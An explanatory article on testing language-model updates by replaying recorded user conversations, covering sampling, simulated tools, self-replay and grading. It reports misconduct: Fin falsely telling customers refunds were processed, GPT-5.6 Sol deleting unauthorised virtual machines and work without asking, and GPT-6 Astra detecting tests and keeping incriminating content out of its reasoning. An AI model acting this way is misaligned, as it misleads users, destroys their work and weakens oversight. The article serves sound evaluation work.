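# Testing Model Updates by Replaying Recorded Inputs

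## What replaying recorded inputs tests

Replaying recorded inputs tests an update to a machine-learning model before the update is released. The developer takes inputs that real users sent to the model now in service (the incumbent), runs the proposed replacement (the candidate) on them, and compares the two models' outputs. Users never see the candidate's outputs during this replay. Teams that build search engines and recommenders have used versions of the method for years. Developers of chatbots and other systems built on large language models now use it too, under names such as backtesting and deployment simulation.

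By mid-2025, Intercom, which sells customer-service software, had moved part of its support assistant, Fin, from OpenAI's GPT-4 to the newer GPT-4.1. According to OpenAI's *Intercom's three lessons for creating a sustainable AI advantage* (2025), a customer story and so partly an advertisement, the team tries new models on transcripts of real support conversations. It checks how well the models follow multi-step instructions, such as those for refunds, keep to Fin's tone and call software functions reliably. The results inform live trials, which compare resolution rates and customer satisfaction under the old and new models before the rollout.

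Suppose one of those transcripts concerns a parcel that never arrived. Fin asks for the order number, the customer sends it and asks for a refund, and the incumbent replies. To replay this, the developer cuts the record off after the customer's second message and has the candidate write its own reply. The remaining record, which ends with the message the model must answer, is called the prefix. A grader (a person, a program or another language model) then scores both replies, checking, for example, whether each one followed the refund policy and whether it claimed to have done something that it had not done.

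Fin's *why not just ship it* describes a release that the team behind the agent had to block. Given more context, Fin behaved more like a human representative and began promising things it couldn't do at the time. For instance, it told customers that it had already processed their refund. The team spent about two more months on prompt changes, backtests and reviews before it had a version that resolved more cases and made fewer false statements than the one it had started with. Each backtest runs a few thousand past conversations offline to find out what the agent would have said or done differently if the change had been live the week before.

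### From replay to a live comparison

A good replay result is not enough to justify switching to the candidate. The customer with the missing parcel never read the candidate's reply, so nobody knows how she would have reacted to it. Developers therefore usually test the candidate further.

In a shadow run, the developer sends live inputs to both models as they arrive and shows users only the incumbent's answers. This tests the candidate on current questions, including kinds that nobody had recorded, and shows how fast it answers under current load. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends shadow runs for high-risk uses in clinical software. The language model runs alongside the existing process, and at first nobody acts on its outputs, so it poses no risk to patients. Recommender teams use a similar method, which Schultzberg and Ottens of the music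 service Spotify call counterfactual logging in *Navigating the Evaluation Funnel to Optimize Iteration Speed for Recommender Systems* (2024). The team stores what several models would have returned for a query when it arrived. Engineers must first get the candidate running in the live system, which isn't necessary for a replay from a sufficiently detailed log.

A canary release goes further by serving the candidate to a small share of users, with a way to withdraw it. This is the first stage that shows whether customers accept the new answers, ask again or demand a human, and whether a refund the candidate orders goes through. Comparing these users with everyone else can still mislead. If the first users all come from one country, or all write on a Monday, they may differ from the rest for reasons unrelated to the model.

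An A/B test removes that doubt by randomly assigning users to the incumbent or the candidate and comparing outcomes. Yahoo called these "bucket tests". *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) gives three reasons not to run one for every idea. The tests take a lot of engineering, they can harm the experience of the users in them, and their results are hard to reproduce because online measures vary so much over time.

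Schultzberg and Ottens cite reports from several large technology companies that only 10 to 20 percent of their ideas succeed, and they point out that evidence against an idea is usually much easier to find than proof in its favour. They argue that an offline test can check conditions that are necessary for success but not sufficient. A candidate that fails one can go straight back to the designers, while one that passes still needs an A/B test to show that it succeeds. The Global E-Commerce Agentic Search Team's *PEAR* (2026) uses the same order in an automated system for improving an online shop's search engine. Candidates go through offline replay, shadow traffic, a rapid online test and then a longer online test, which is the basis for the decision. A candidate moves up only if the confidence interval at its current stage supports a positive effect. The score in the first two stages,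 which are offline, is a model's estimate of how well the results would do, while the score in the online stages comes from what shoppers did.

A case from Nubank, a bank whose card-support agent serves customers in Brazil, shows how far those two kinds of evidence can differ. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes how the bank replaced the agent's model, GPT-5.2, with the open-weight model Qwen3.5. The team screened candidates on conversations with simulated customers rather than recorded ones, and used simulated tool results in place of the bank's own systems. Offline, Qwen3.5 failed to complete 22.6 percent of conversations, against 37.6 percent for GPT-5.2. But on a test of retrieving information it failed in 35.2 percent of cases, against 2.4 percent, and the team revised the prompt to reduce that rate. In the live A/B test, the share of sessions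 that customers finished without asking for a human rose by 8.82 percentage points. Satisfaction did not change significantly (−1.21 points, with a 95 percent interval from −3.97 to 1.55), and the 95th-percentile response time fell by a quarter. Nobody could have predicted those three results from the offline failure rates. Alcobaça and colleagues say that simulated tools leave the bank's systems, their delays and the side effects of real actions untested, and the same is true of a replay with simulated tools.

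The Nubank work also gives a reason to use recorded inputs instead of simulated ones. Customers wrote 50 words or fewer in total in 89.0 percent of the real conversations, but in only 22.4 percent of the simulated ones. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI study that used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, is the fullest public test of replay so far. It identifies three problems with handwritten test suites. They cover only the situations their writers thought of, prompts chosen because they provoke failures reveal little about how often failures happen, and models can often tell that they are being tested. OpenAI's shorter account of the study, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), reports that GPT-5.2 judged 5.4 percent of real traffic to be a test, compared with 5.1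 percent of replayed traffic and almost 100 percent of traditional evaluations.

### What the log holds

How much developers can learn from a replay depends on how well the log lets them judge answers that were never given. For a classifier, the log can contain everything they need. Suppose a spam filter's log holds emails that people have since correctly marked as spam or not spam. Those labels stay true whichever filter reads the emails, so the developer can run the candidate over the log, count its errors and compare them with the incumbent's.

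A chat log holds the prefix, the incumbent's one answer, and the user's reaction to that answer. These reactions are useful. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) reports that reasoning models can find previously unknown kinds of misbehaviour from the way users respond. But the reactions are evidence about the incumbent. A customer who wrote "that's not what I asked" was responding to a reply that the candidate might never have given, and the log holds no reaction to the candidate's own reply.

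Recommenders fall in between. The log shows which results users clicked, and those clicks help evaluate the candidate when it returns some of the same results. Schultzberg and Ottens warn that results only the candidate returns have no recorded clicks, and that clicks depend partly on an item's position on the page.

A replay of a chat model therefore needs a grader. The grader should score both models' answers, because its scores for the candidate and the current model's record of customer satisfaction are different measures.

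### The quantity wanted and the quantity measured

What Intercom or Nubank wants to know is a difference in outcomes. Let *Y* be whatever the company cares about in a conversation, say 1 if the assistant solves the customer's problem and 0 if it does not. The quantity wanted is

Δ = E[*Y* if the candidate serves future users] − E[*Y* if the incumbent serves them],

where E stands for the average over the conversations to come. A replay yields something else:

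*D* = (1/*n*) Σ [*g*(*x*, candidate's answer) − *g*(*x*, incumbent's answer)],

that is, the average over *n* recorded prefixes *x* of the difference between the scores *g* that the grader gives the two answers. If the grader finds a false promise in 30 of 2,000 replies by the incumbent and in 70 of 2,000 by the candidate, then *D* for that fault is two percentage points. No future customer enters into the sum, and neither does anyone's satisfaction.

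To infer Δ from *D*, a developer has to assume that future inputs will resemble the recorded ones, that the replay reproduces the conditions in which the model is used, that the grader measures what matters, and that the model's answer does not affect later events. None of these assumptions is ever exactly true, so in practice the developer has to judge how badly each one fails.

Input shift is a difference between the recorded inputs and the later ones. Williams and colleagues list new applications, world events, new third-party tools and the seasons as causes, and they treat a forecast from replay as conditional on the kind of traffic in the sample. The update can also cause input shift. For example, once users learn that the updated assistant can issue refunds, more of them will ask for one.

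To reproduce the conditions of service, a developer has to give the candidate the same standing instructions, documents and tools that it would have in real use. Differences between the two cause environment error. The developer can look for this error before release by replaying the incumbent on its own recorded inputs (a self-replay) and checking whether it behaves as it did in service. For a recommender, Schultzberg and Ottens want the replay to return the results that users really got, and to return them again on a second run. That is too strict for a language model that picks its words partly at random, so the developer has to compare rates of behaviour instead. Williams and colleagues made this comparison, and most of their largest forecast errors seem to have come from the environment rather than from changed inputs. They also found that the two kinds of error can partly cancel, so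 an accurate forecast does not prove that both assumptions held.

Whether a grader measures the right thing depends on what the developer has decided matters. At Nubank, an ideal grader of whether customers got by without a human would have shown a large improvement from the new model, while an ideal grader of satisfaction would have shown roughly none. Fin's team says it would have shipped a worse agent if the automated judge hadn't detected the false promises.

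The assumption about later events is the hardest to see in a table of results. The customer's next message in the log responds to the incumbent's reply, so once the candidate writes a different reply, the rest of the record no longer applies. Williams and colleagues regenerate only one reply. A subtler problem is that a prefix taken from the middle of a conversation contains the incumbent's earlier replies, so the candidate has to continue a discussion it might have steered elsewhere. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues saw no meaningful improvement in their estimates from simulating several turns. That is believable for their purpose, which was to count how often single replies contain some fault. Stopping after one reply is much harder to justify for a refund dispute that takes six messages to settle.

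### Two methods called replay

In the research literature, "replay" is also the name of an older method from the study of contextual bandits, which are rules that choose one of several options for each visitor and learn only how the chosen option did. The term "bandit" comes from slot machines, where a gambler learns only what the arm he pulled pays (van Emden and Kaptein, 2018, *contextual*). Yahoo's front-page log, for example, recorded a click or no click only for the article on display. *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (2010) set out a way to test a new rule on such a log, and Li and colleagues then developed it under the name of replay and compared its estimates with live results. The evaluator goes through a log from a period when the site picked articles at random, keeps the entries where the new rule would have chosen the article the visitor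 saw, and discards the rest. With 20 articles to choose from, about one entry in 20 remains.

Regenerating outputs on old inputs seems to have grown out of engineering practice and has had many names. Schultzberg and Ottens describe it for recommenders as counterfactual reconstruction, which involves logging everything that any model would need to rebuild what a user would have seen. Fin's team took the word "backtest" from finance. Williams and colleagues point to 2013 work on online advertising by Léon Bottou and others, who treated a change to a deployed system as a question about what would have happened otherwise.

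The bandit method needs no grader because every entry it keeps includes a real person's response to the option that the new rule chose. However, it needs logs with some randomness and a short list of options. Two language models will almost never write the same 200-word reply to a customer, so keeping only matching outputs would leave almost no entries. Regeneration keeps every entry but uses a grader's judgement in place of the missing response.

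## Choosing the recorded inputs and rebuilding the conditions

To learn how a candidate model will behave once deployed, a developer has to test it on a representative sample of real conversations, under conditions close to those the current model ran under. Sampling comes first because it determines which users and uses the results apply to.

### Drawing the sample

The developer first decides which traffic is eligible. It should come from the product being updated, so a shop replacing the model in its refund assistant uses conversations with that assistant, not with its sales bot. Williams and colleagues wanted forecasts for ChatGPT's "Thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer. About 700,000 of their 1.3 million conversations came from two weeks of GPT-5.4 traffic in March 2026, and about 200,000 each came from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

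The next choice is the unit of sampling, which can be a single user message (a turn), a conversation or a user. Williams and colleagues sampled turns, so a conversation with 20 user messages had 20 chances of entering the sample, and their results are rates per reply. Suppose 900 customers send one message each and another 100 send ten each. Those 100 are a tenth of the customers but write more than half of the messages, so a per-turn rate mostly reflects their messages. A developer who wants to know how many customers will encounter a fault has to sample customers and replay all of their turns. Rates for different units can differ widely. For example, a fault in one reply in 1,000 affects about one in 100 conversations of ten replies, if the faults occur independently.

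Some replays use only the last reply of each conversation. OpenAI did this before it released GPT-5.5, according to the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model. This gives every conversation equal weight, but last replies are not representative of the rest of a conversation. A customer may stop writing because she has her refund or because she has given up, and neither moment is much like the middle of a dispute.

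The simplest way to choose turns is to sample uniformly, so that every eligible turn has the same chance of selection. The share of faulty replies in the sample then directly estimates the share in the traffic. However, rare situations hardly appear in such a sample. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A replay of one million conversations has less than a 10 percent chance of including it.

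Sampling by stratum helps with some of these cases. The developer divides the traffic into groups (strata), takes extra conversations from the groups where faults are likely or costly, and then weights each group's result by its true share of the traffic:

*r* = Σ *W*ₛ *r*ₛ,

where *W*ₛ is the share of eligible traffic in group *s* and *r*ₛ is the rate of faults in the sample from that group. Say that refund requests make up 2 percent of a shop's support traffic. A uniform sample of 5,000 turns would contain only about 100 of them, so the developer takes 1,000 refund turns and 4,000 others. If the candidate makes a false promise in 50 of the refund turns and 4 of the others, its overall rate is 0.02 × 5% + 0.98 × 0.1%, or about 0.2 percent. Someone who forgot the weights would report 54 in 5,000, which is more than five times too high. Williams and colleagues sampled uniformly and leave this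 kind of skewed sampling to future work. They also note that it can't find failures that none of the old conversations would provoke.

Then the developer cuts each conversation after the chosen user message to get the prefix. This is easy with a chatbot, but a single reply from an agent can include hundreds of tool calls and their results, all of which must be removed. If the result of the incumbent's order lookup stays in the prefix, the candidate gets credit for a lookup it didn't make.

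Finally, before running the candidate, the developer removes identifying data. Williams and colleagues did this automatically, before they used any conversation, and published only aggregate rates and comparisons. Removing the data protects customers but alters the input. If the software blanks out an order number, the candidate may ask for a number that the customer has already given, and a grader may count the question as a fault. OpenAI suspected a problem of this kind when GPT-5.5 appeared, in the replay, to state made-up facts more often than GPT-5.4 did. The company thought that its removal of identifying data might be causing false alarms, possibly more for one model than for the other. Replacing the real number with a made-up one, used consistently through the conversation, should do less damage than a blank, although the made-up number still won't match anything in the order database.

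### What each exclusion does to the claim

Williams and colleagues excluded a good deal of traffic, and they say their estimates best represent the traffic that remained. Each exclusion leaves out something different.

The conversations came only from people who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, and they excluded temporary chats, which ChatGPT keeps out of a user's history. People who refuse permission or use temporary chats may well be asking about more private matters. If so, the measured rates of unsafe replies about self-harm, for example, could be lower than the true rates across ChatGPT as a whole. This is a guess about people's motives, and testing it would require reading conversations they chose not to share.

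Excluding OpenAI's own employees probably makes the sample better, since they are likely to use ChatGPT partly to test it. But the sample also leaves out ChatGPT Enterprise, so the forecasts don't cover people who use ChatGPT through their employer and may give it different documents and work than people do at home.

Leaving out API traffic removes every product that other companies build on OpenAI's models. Those companies write their own standing instructions and connect their own tools. A company like Intercom therefore can't learn much from a reassuring ChatGPT forecast about how the same model would handle refunds, and has to run its own replay. Leaving out Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, removes most of the cases in which the model edits files and runs commands, where a mistake can destroy something.

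Williams and colleagues excluded conversations with file attachments because their software could not process them. The sample therefore systematically misses failures in handling attachments, such as a model claiming to have read a whole contract after looking at only the first page.

In the formula above, excluded traffic is a group with a weight but no sample, and extra data from the other groups cannot be used to estimate its rate. The exclusion affects a comparison of two models less than it affects an absolute rate, provided that the update changes behaviour by about the same amount inside and outside the sample. That would be a poor assumption for an update meant mainly to improve the handling of attached files.

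### Candidates trained on the same log

A log can also favour the candidate, because the developer may have trained the candidate on the conversations in it. The developer could not have trained the incumbent on them, since they took place after its training.

This could easily happen at a large AI company. OpenAI lists information that users provide among GPT-5.5's training data, and Williams and colleagues sampled only users who had agreed to let their data improve OpenAI's models. So the permission that allows a conversation to be replayed may also allow it to be used for training. This doesn't show that any replayed conversation ended up in a training set, but a developer has to check.

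The direction of the bias depends on how the developer used the conversations. A candidate that learned to imitate the incumbent's replies will tend to repeat them, and the replay will show too little change. If the developer instead used customers' complaints to work out better replies, the candidate will do better on these conversations than on new ones, and the replay will show too much improvement.

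The cleanest solution is to replay only conversations recorded after the developer stopped collecting training data for the candidate. If that leaves too few, the developer can pick a random share of users at the start of the project and keep everything they write out of training. Setting aside individual conversations protects less well, because the same customer often returns with the same question. Scoring the candidate separately on conversations it trained on and conversations it didn't also helps, because the gap between the two scores gives a rough idea of how much the overlap inflates its score.

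### Restoring what the incumbent had

When the customer wrote about her missing parcel, the assistant also had a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), a passage from the refund policy, the result of an order lookup and the day's date. The replay needs to give the candidate model all of these along with her message.

If the update comes with a new system prompt, the candidate should run with that prompt. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes replays of coding tasks in which each model ran with its own system prompt, in the same surrounding software as the live agent. Such a replay tests the model and prompt together, so the developer can't tell which of them caused a difference. Prompts also change while a model is in service. Williams and colleagues could not cleanly interpret week-to-week changes in misbehaviour, partly because OpenAI had updated the system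 prompts in the meantime. A useful log records which prompt version was in use for each reply.

Sampling settings include the length limit, the temperature (how much randomness goes into the choice of words) and, for models that reason before answering, the reasoning effort. Reasoning effort can matter a lot. When GPT-5.6 Sol replaced GPT-5.5 as a coding agent inside OpenAI, it more often went beyond what users had asked for. In the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI attributes this partly to the model's greater persistence at the highest reasoning efforts, which the company's staff use widely. A replay at a lower reasoning effort might have missed much of the problem.

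Retrieved documents are harder to restore. The developer can save the passages that the incumbent received, but a candidate that used different search terms would have found other passages. The developer therefore needs copies of the whole document collection and the order database from the day of the recording. The date given to the candidate must also match that day. If the customer wrote in March that her parcel was due yesterday, a candidate given a June date may refuse her a refund because the 30-day limit has passed.

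Developers also have to decide whether to include the safety filters used with a model in deployment. OpenAI left them out when it replayed recorded inputs through GPT-5.5, so it expected fewer prohibited replies in real use than its estimates implied.

Recommenders have the same difficulty, but with more components that can change. Schultzberg and Ottens point out that in a modern search system, other models and business rules also affect what appears on the page. Engineers retrain those models, and items are added and removed. A log meant for rebuilding results can therefore easily be less accurate than one that stores several models' results at the time of the query.

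### Self-replay as a control

Developers can't inspect every one of these conditions, but they can test them all at once with a self-replay, in which the incumbent model answers the recorded inputs again. The same grader scores the new replies and the ones users received. Because the model and the inputs are the same, any difference in scores larger than chance would produce must come from the conditions, such as a missing document, a wrong setting or the removal of identifying data.

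A candidate can look better than the incumbent just because replay conditions differ from live ones. Suppose the incumbent made false promises in 400 of 20,000 live replies, and the candidate makes them in 300 of 20,000 replayed ones. The developer then runs a self-replay and finds that the incumbent makes only 220 false promises under the replay's conditions, perhaps because a broken connection stops both models from looking up refunds. The candidate is therefore worse than the incumbent when both are tested under the same conditions.

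In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI makes a like-for-like comparison between replays of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 on the same ChatGPT traffic. It says that this avoids some of the distortion from an imperfect simulation. The distortion cancels only if it affects both models about equally, and OpenAI's doubts about invented facts in GPT-5.5 suggest that it may not.

OpenAI also compared the self-replay of GPT-5.5 with that model's live record, one kind of misbehaviour at a time. The median error factor was 1.5, meaning that in a typical category the higher of the two rates was 1.5 times the lower. Even a perfect replay would show some gap by chance, especially for rare faults, where the counts are small. OpenAI therefore calculated the range in which the error would fall about 90 percent of the time if the true rates were equal. Some categories fell within that range, but several fell outside it, so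 the environment was still distorting the rates for those.

After a release, the developer can go further and separate environment error from input shift. Williams and colleagues did so for GPT-5.4. Before its release, they had to run it on conversations from GPT-5.2. Afterwards they could also run it on its own conversations, and the ratio of forecast to actual rate then split into two parts:

(GPT-5.4 on GPT-5.2's inputs ÷ GPT-5.4 live) = (GPT-5.4 on GPT-5.2's inputs ÷ GPT-5.4 on its own inputs) × (GPT-5.4 on its own inputs ÷ GPT-5.4 live).

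The first factor on the right compares different inputs under the same model and simulation, and the second compares different conditions on the same inputs. The largest error, which concerned the model's habit of using the web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something, seems to have come mainly from the second factor. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause of environment error was that they had generated replies through different software from the live service. They say they have since fixed this.

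For the stricter check that recommenders allow, in which the live model's rebuilt results should match those served, Schultzberg and Ottens suggest two measures. The Jaccard index is the number of items that appear in both lists divided by the number that appear in either. If a user saw songs A, B, C, D and E and the reconstruction returns A, B, C, D and F, the index is 4/6, or about 0.67. It ignores order, so they add Spearman's rank correlation, which for *n* items without ties is

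ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / [*n*(*n*² − 1)],

where *d* is the difference between an item's positions in the two lists. If the reconstruction has the right five songs but swaps the first two, the Jaccard index is a perfect 1 and ρ is 0.9. Schultzberg and Ottens set no general threshold, but they warn that the method quickly loses its value once the differences become substantial.

Passing a self-replay doesn't prove that the conditions are right for the candidate. If the replay lacks a tool that the incumbent never used, the incumbent will behave normally, but a candidate that would have used the tool often won't.

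### Agents and simulated tools

Agents make the conditions much harder to rebuild. A coding agent reads and changes files, runs programs and sends requests to other computers, and each step depends on the results of earlier ones. Williams and colleagues say that a typical run can involve hundreds of tool calls that depend on, or change, something outside the conversation. Restoring everything those calls rely on to its state on a past date is often impossible in practice.

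Connecting the candidate to the real systems would avoid the reconstruction, but the test could then cause the harm it is meant to detect. The GPT-5.6 card gives an example from OpenAI's internal use. A user had authorised GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three virtual machines (computers simulated in software). The model couldn't find them where it looked, so it chose three others without asking, killed the processes running on them and force-removed working directories. It later acknowledged that some unsaved work might be lost. A candidate replayed with live access could do the same. Even if the candidate made no mistakes, a shop that replayed 2,000 approved refunds this way would pay them all a second time.

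When the candidate issues a command, Williams and colleagues instead have another language model write what the real system would plausibly have returned. They gave this model four aids.

- The original trajectory, meaning the full record of what the incumbent did and what its tools returned. If the candidate makes a call that the incumbent also made, the simulator can repeat the recorded result. It can also reproduce temporary failures, which matters because unexpected tool failures often lead models to misbehave. This aid becomes less useful as the candidate's path moves away from the incumbent's.
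- A copy of the code as it stood at the time, in an isolated container. The simulator can run commands there and return the real output, as long as they need no network or other outside system.
- A searchable database of tool calls and responses from other conversations, which gives the simulator examples of what a particular tool's output looks like.
- Read-only connections to network services, so that the simulator can look things up without changing them.

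The last two methods have drawbacks that a company should consider before copying them. A database of past responses may put one customer's details into the replay of another customer's conversation. Read-only connections return what a service holds now, which may differ from what it held when the user wrote.

The test used roughly 120,000 Codex trajectories from OpenAI's own employees. Williams and colleagues sampled them uniformly, but only from tasks for which they had the full state of the code. OpenAI similarly limited its later replay of GPT-6 Astra to tasks whose conversation and workspace it could recover. Tasks done directly on a live production system are hard to recover and easy to get badly wrong, so such a sample may underrepresent the riskiest work.

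To measure realism, Williams and colleagues showed a judge based on GPT-5.4 the shared prefix and two continuations in random order, and asked it to pick the original. GPT-5.4 had used real tools in the original, while GPT-5.5 had used simulated tools in the replay. The judge mistook the replay for the original in 11.6 percent of pairs without the aids and in 49.5 percent with all four, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. Each aid they tested separately also seemed to help.

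A score near 50 percent means that this judge could not tell the two apart, though a better judge might have. Williams and colleagues tried to make the task hard by alternately improving the simulator's instructions and the judge's over eight rounds. But the judge and the simulator both ran on GPT-5.4, so they may have had the same blind spots.

A simulated response can look real and still be wrong. If the simulator reports that a payment went through when the real bank would have rejected it, the transcript looks normal, but the candidate never faces the rejection that might have led it to do something rash. Averages also hide rare errors. In OpenAI's replay of GPT-6 Astra, the most serious flagged behaviour appeared in 0.063 percent of tasks. A simulator could distort all of those tasks without noticeably changing a score of 49.5 percent.

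Self-replay is therefore the more useful check here too, because it measures the rates the developer wants to know. When Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4 on its own internal coding tasks with simulated tools, the various kinds of misbehaviour occurred at rates similar to those in the real traffic.

Scores for later models have fallen below parity. The GPT-5.5 card reports that a judge picked the original 52.5 percent of the time, so the replay won 47.5 percent. That simulator had the original trajectory and the time-matched code. With all four aids, replays of GPT-5.6 Sol won 42 percent of the time, and OpenAI gives 42.6 percent for GPT-6 Astra. This does not necessarily mean the simulator got worse, because the judge for the last two models was GPT-5.6 Sol, which may be better than GPT-5.4 at spotting a fake. A new model's style may also reveal which version is the replay, however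 realistic the tools are.

### Whether models take a replay for a test

A model that believes it is being tested may behave better than it would with a real customer, or more carelessly if it decides nothing is at stake. Replay should reduce this problem, because real people wrote the inputs. Williams and colleagues tested that idea on GPT-5.2 in three ways. First, they gave a separate copy of the model a whole conversation and asked whether it was real use or an evaluation. Second, a monitor searched GPT-5.2's reasoning for statements that it was being evaluated. Third, another monitor searched for "metagaming", which means reasoning about how others will grade or oversee the work.

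| Measure (GPT-5.2) | Live traffic | Replay | Conventional evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as an evaluation when asked | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning states that it is an evaluation | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0–26.8% |
| Reasoning about grading or oversight | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76.0% |

The classifier seems to have relied largely on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to put the answer in a file called solution.py. Its mistakes on live traffic mostly involved users testing the model's abilities or seeking help with schoolwork. The zeros in the second row come from tests of ability, such as math and coding problems, while the figures above 1 percent come from tests designed to provoke scheming or cheating.

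Real wording may explain much of this result, whether or not the sample is representative. OpenAI says that many of its older evaluations also draw on production traffic and don't have this problem. The close match between live and replayed traffic is also less surprising because GPT-5.2 was replaying its own conversations, so most of what the classifier read was a real prefix followed by one reply from the same model. The experiment shows that an ordinary chat replay doesn't look like a test to GPT-5.2, but not how a more perceptive candidate would react, particularly one working with simulated tools.

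GPT-6 Astra is such a candidate, and its results are less reassuring. OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6 percent of runs, compared with 2.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76 percent in the original traffic. In a later replay of 50,319 tasks, the rates were 8.83 percent for Astra, 4.76 percent for the cheaper GPT-6 Sol, 2.56 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.75 percent for the original traffic.

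OpenAI points out that several models produced the original traffic, and considers the judge's 42.6 percent a better guide. The objection is partly fair, since 0.76 percent is not the live rate of any one model. But the judge sees two finished transcripts side by side, while the candidate can try a command and notice that the answer makes no sense. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Astra in environments where language models simulated every tool. It found that Astra often considered whether the setting was simulated and sometimes correctly identified inaccuracies.

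Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol worked on the same tasks, so the gap between them probably reflects the models more than the tasks. Yet GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was also nearly four times that of the original traffic, which suggests that something about the replay also reveals that it isn't live work. Comparing how often Astra voices suspicion in replay and in live internal work would test this. OpenAI reports a related comparison, in which rates of metagaming in production and in replay were almost identical, and takes this as support for its method. It is some support, but a coding agent may think about oversight while fully believing that the work is real, because in Codex a second model reviews certain commands and can block them.

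Conventional tests still look far more artificial to Astra than replay does. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested Astra in environments built to tempt models into deception and sabotage. Astra voiced awareness of being tested in 41.1 percent of runs at its second-highest reasoning effort and 50.6 percent at the highest.

The suspicion matters for the release if it made Astra look safer than it is. Astra received 53 percent fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol, and 57 percent fewer when OpenAI dropped every task in which either model had voiced awareness. Voiced suspicion therefore doesn't account for Astra's better result, though unvoiced suspicion could still account for part of it. OpenAI found in its own tests that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to put incriminating information there, so counting voiced suspicions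 is a weaker check on Astra than it was on earlier models.

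## Scoring open-ended outputs

Once the candidate has answered the recorded messages, the developer must judge whether its answers are better or worse than the incumbent's. Free-form text is much harder to compare than a spam filter's labels, because a message can have several good replies. When the customer writes about her missing parcel, a good assistant might refund her, offer a replacement or first ask whether a neighbour took the parcel in, and it could word each reply in many ways.

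Comparing the wording of replies doesn't help much. Two good replies may share few words, while "we have refunded you" and "we have not refunded you" differ by only one. The same model also writes different replies on different runs, so if the incumbent promised a refund in the log and the candidate didn't in the replay, the update may not be the cause. The developer can run the incumbent twice on the same messages and count how often the grader's verdict changes. An update that changed nothing would produce about as many changed verdicts.

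Customers' ratings in the log, like their other reactions, apply only to the incumbent's replies, but they are still useful for checking a grader. A grader that gives high marks to replies customers complained about probably needs better instructions.

### Four kinds of score

A program can exactly check the parts of a reply that have one right answer, such as whether the assistant called the refund function with the right order number or whether a date matches the order database. These checks take almost no compute and give the same result every time. But they can't measure whether the rest of the message was clear or honest, and a badly written check fails good replies, such as one that says "thirty days" when the program accepts only "30 days".

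A rubric is a list of criteria, each worth some points, that a grader applies to each reply. HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, uses rubrics. Rubrics give partial credit and let a developer see which criteria a candidate missed. However, someone has to write criteria that fit each situation, and long answers tend to score higher because they have more chances to meet a criterion.

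In a pairwise comparison, the grader sees both replies and picks the better one. This suits qualities that are easier to compare than to define, such as tone. However, the win rate doesn't measure whether either reply was acceptable. A candidate could win 600 of 1,000 pairs by being slightly more polite, yet invent refunds in 20 of the 400 it loses, compared with five invented by the incumbent. The order of the replies can also influence the grader, so the developer should show each pair in both orders, or at least in random order.

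Counting named faults means asking a yes-or-no question about each reply. Williams and colleagues did this for 20 faults. Eleven concern prohibited or unsafe content, such as harassment or encouraging a user's delusions, and nine concern deception and other unwanted behaviour. One of the nine, "misrepresenting work completion", would cover Fin's false claims that it had processed a refund. Another, "confirmation hacking", means asking for needless confirmation instead of doing the task. The graders were copies of GPT-5 Thinking at high reasoning effort, and each labelled only the last reply in a conversation. Williams and colleagues fixed each grader's instructions before measuring, so they could apply the same measure to live traffic later.

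For a release decision, fault rates seem the most useful of the four. A company can say in advance how many false promises it would tolerate per 10,000 replies, whereas few people could say what a rubric score of 57 is worth. But fault rates miss faults that nobody listed, and when a fault is rare, a grader's mistakes can easily outnumber the real cases. A sensible replay therefore uses exact checks wherever they work, fault rates for anything that could block the release, and pairwise comparisons to check whether ordinary replies got better.

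### Units and length

A developer can count factual errors per claim or per response, and the choice can change the result. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on conversations in which users had flagged factual errors by earlier models. According to the system card, GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23 percent more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but its responses contained a factual error only 3 percent less often. The two figures differ because GPT-5.5 makes more claims per response.

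Suppose the incumbent makes 20 claims per answer, each with an independent 2 percent chance of being wrong. Then 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33.2 percent, of its answers contain an error. If a candidate makes 26 claims per answer, each with an independent 1.5 percent chance of being wrong, then 1 − 0.985²⁶, or 32.5 percent, of its answers contain an error. The candidate's error rate per claim is a quarter lower, but users see an answer with an error almost as often because each answer makes more claims.

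The best figure to use depends on how people use the answers. If one false statement about refunds is enough to cause a dispute, the company should count faulty answers. If readers look up single facts in a long answer, the error rate per claim is closer to what they experience. Reporting both figures, along with the number of claims per answer, is safest.

Answer length can change which model scores higher, as it did when OpenAI compared GPT-5 with GPT-5.1 on HealthBench. To estimate how much length alone adds to a score, OpenAI ran several models at different verbosity settings and fitted a straight line to the results. It then subtracted 2.99 points for every 500 characters above 2,000 and added points at the same rate for answers below 2,000.

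| HealthBench | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean length (characters) | 2,904 | 4,222 |
| Score before adjustment | 63.1 | 64.2 |
| Adjustment | −5.4 | −13.3 |
| Score after adjustment | 57.7 | 50.9 |

Of the five models in the card, GPT-5.1 has the highest score before the adjustment and the lowest after it.

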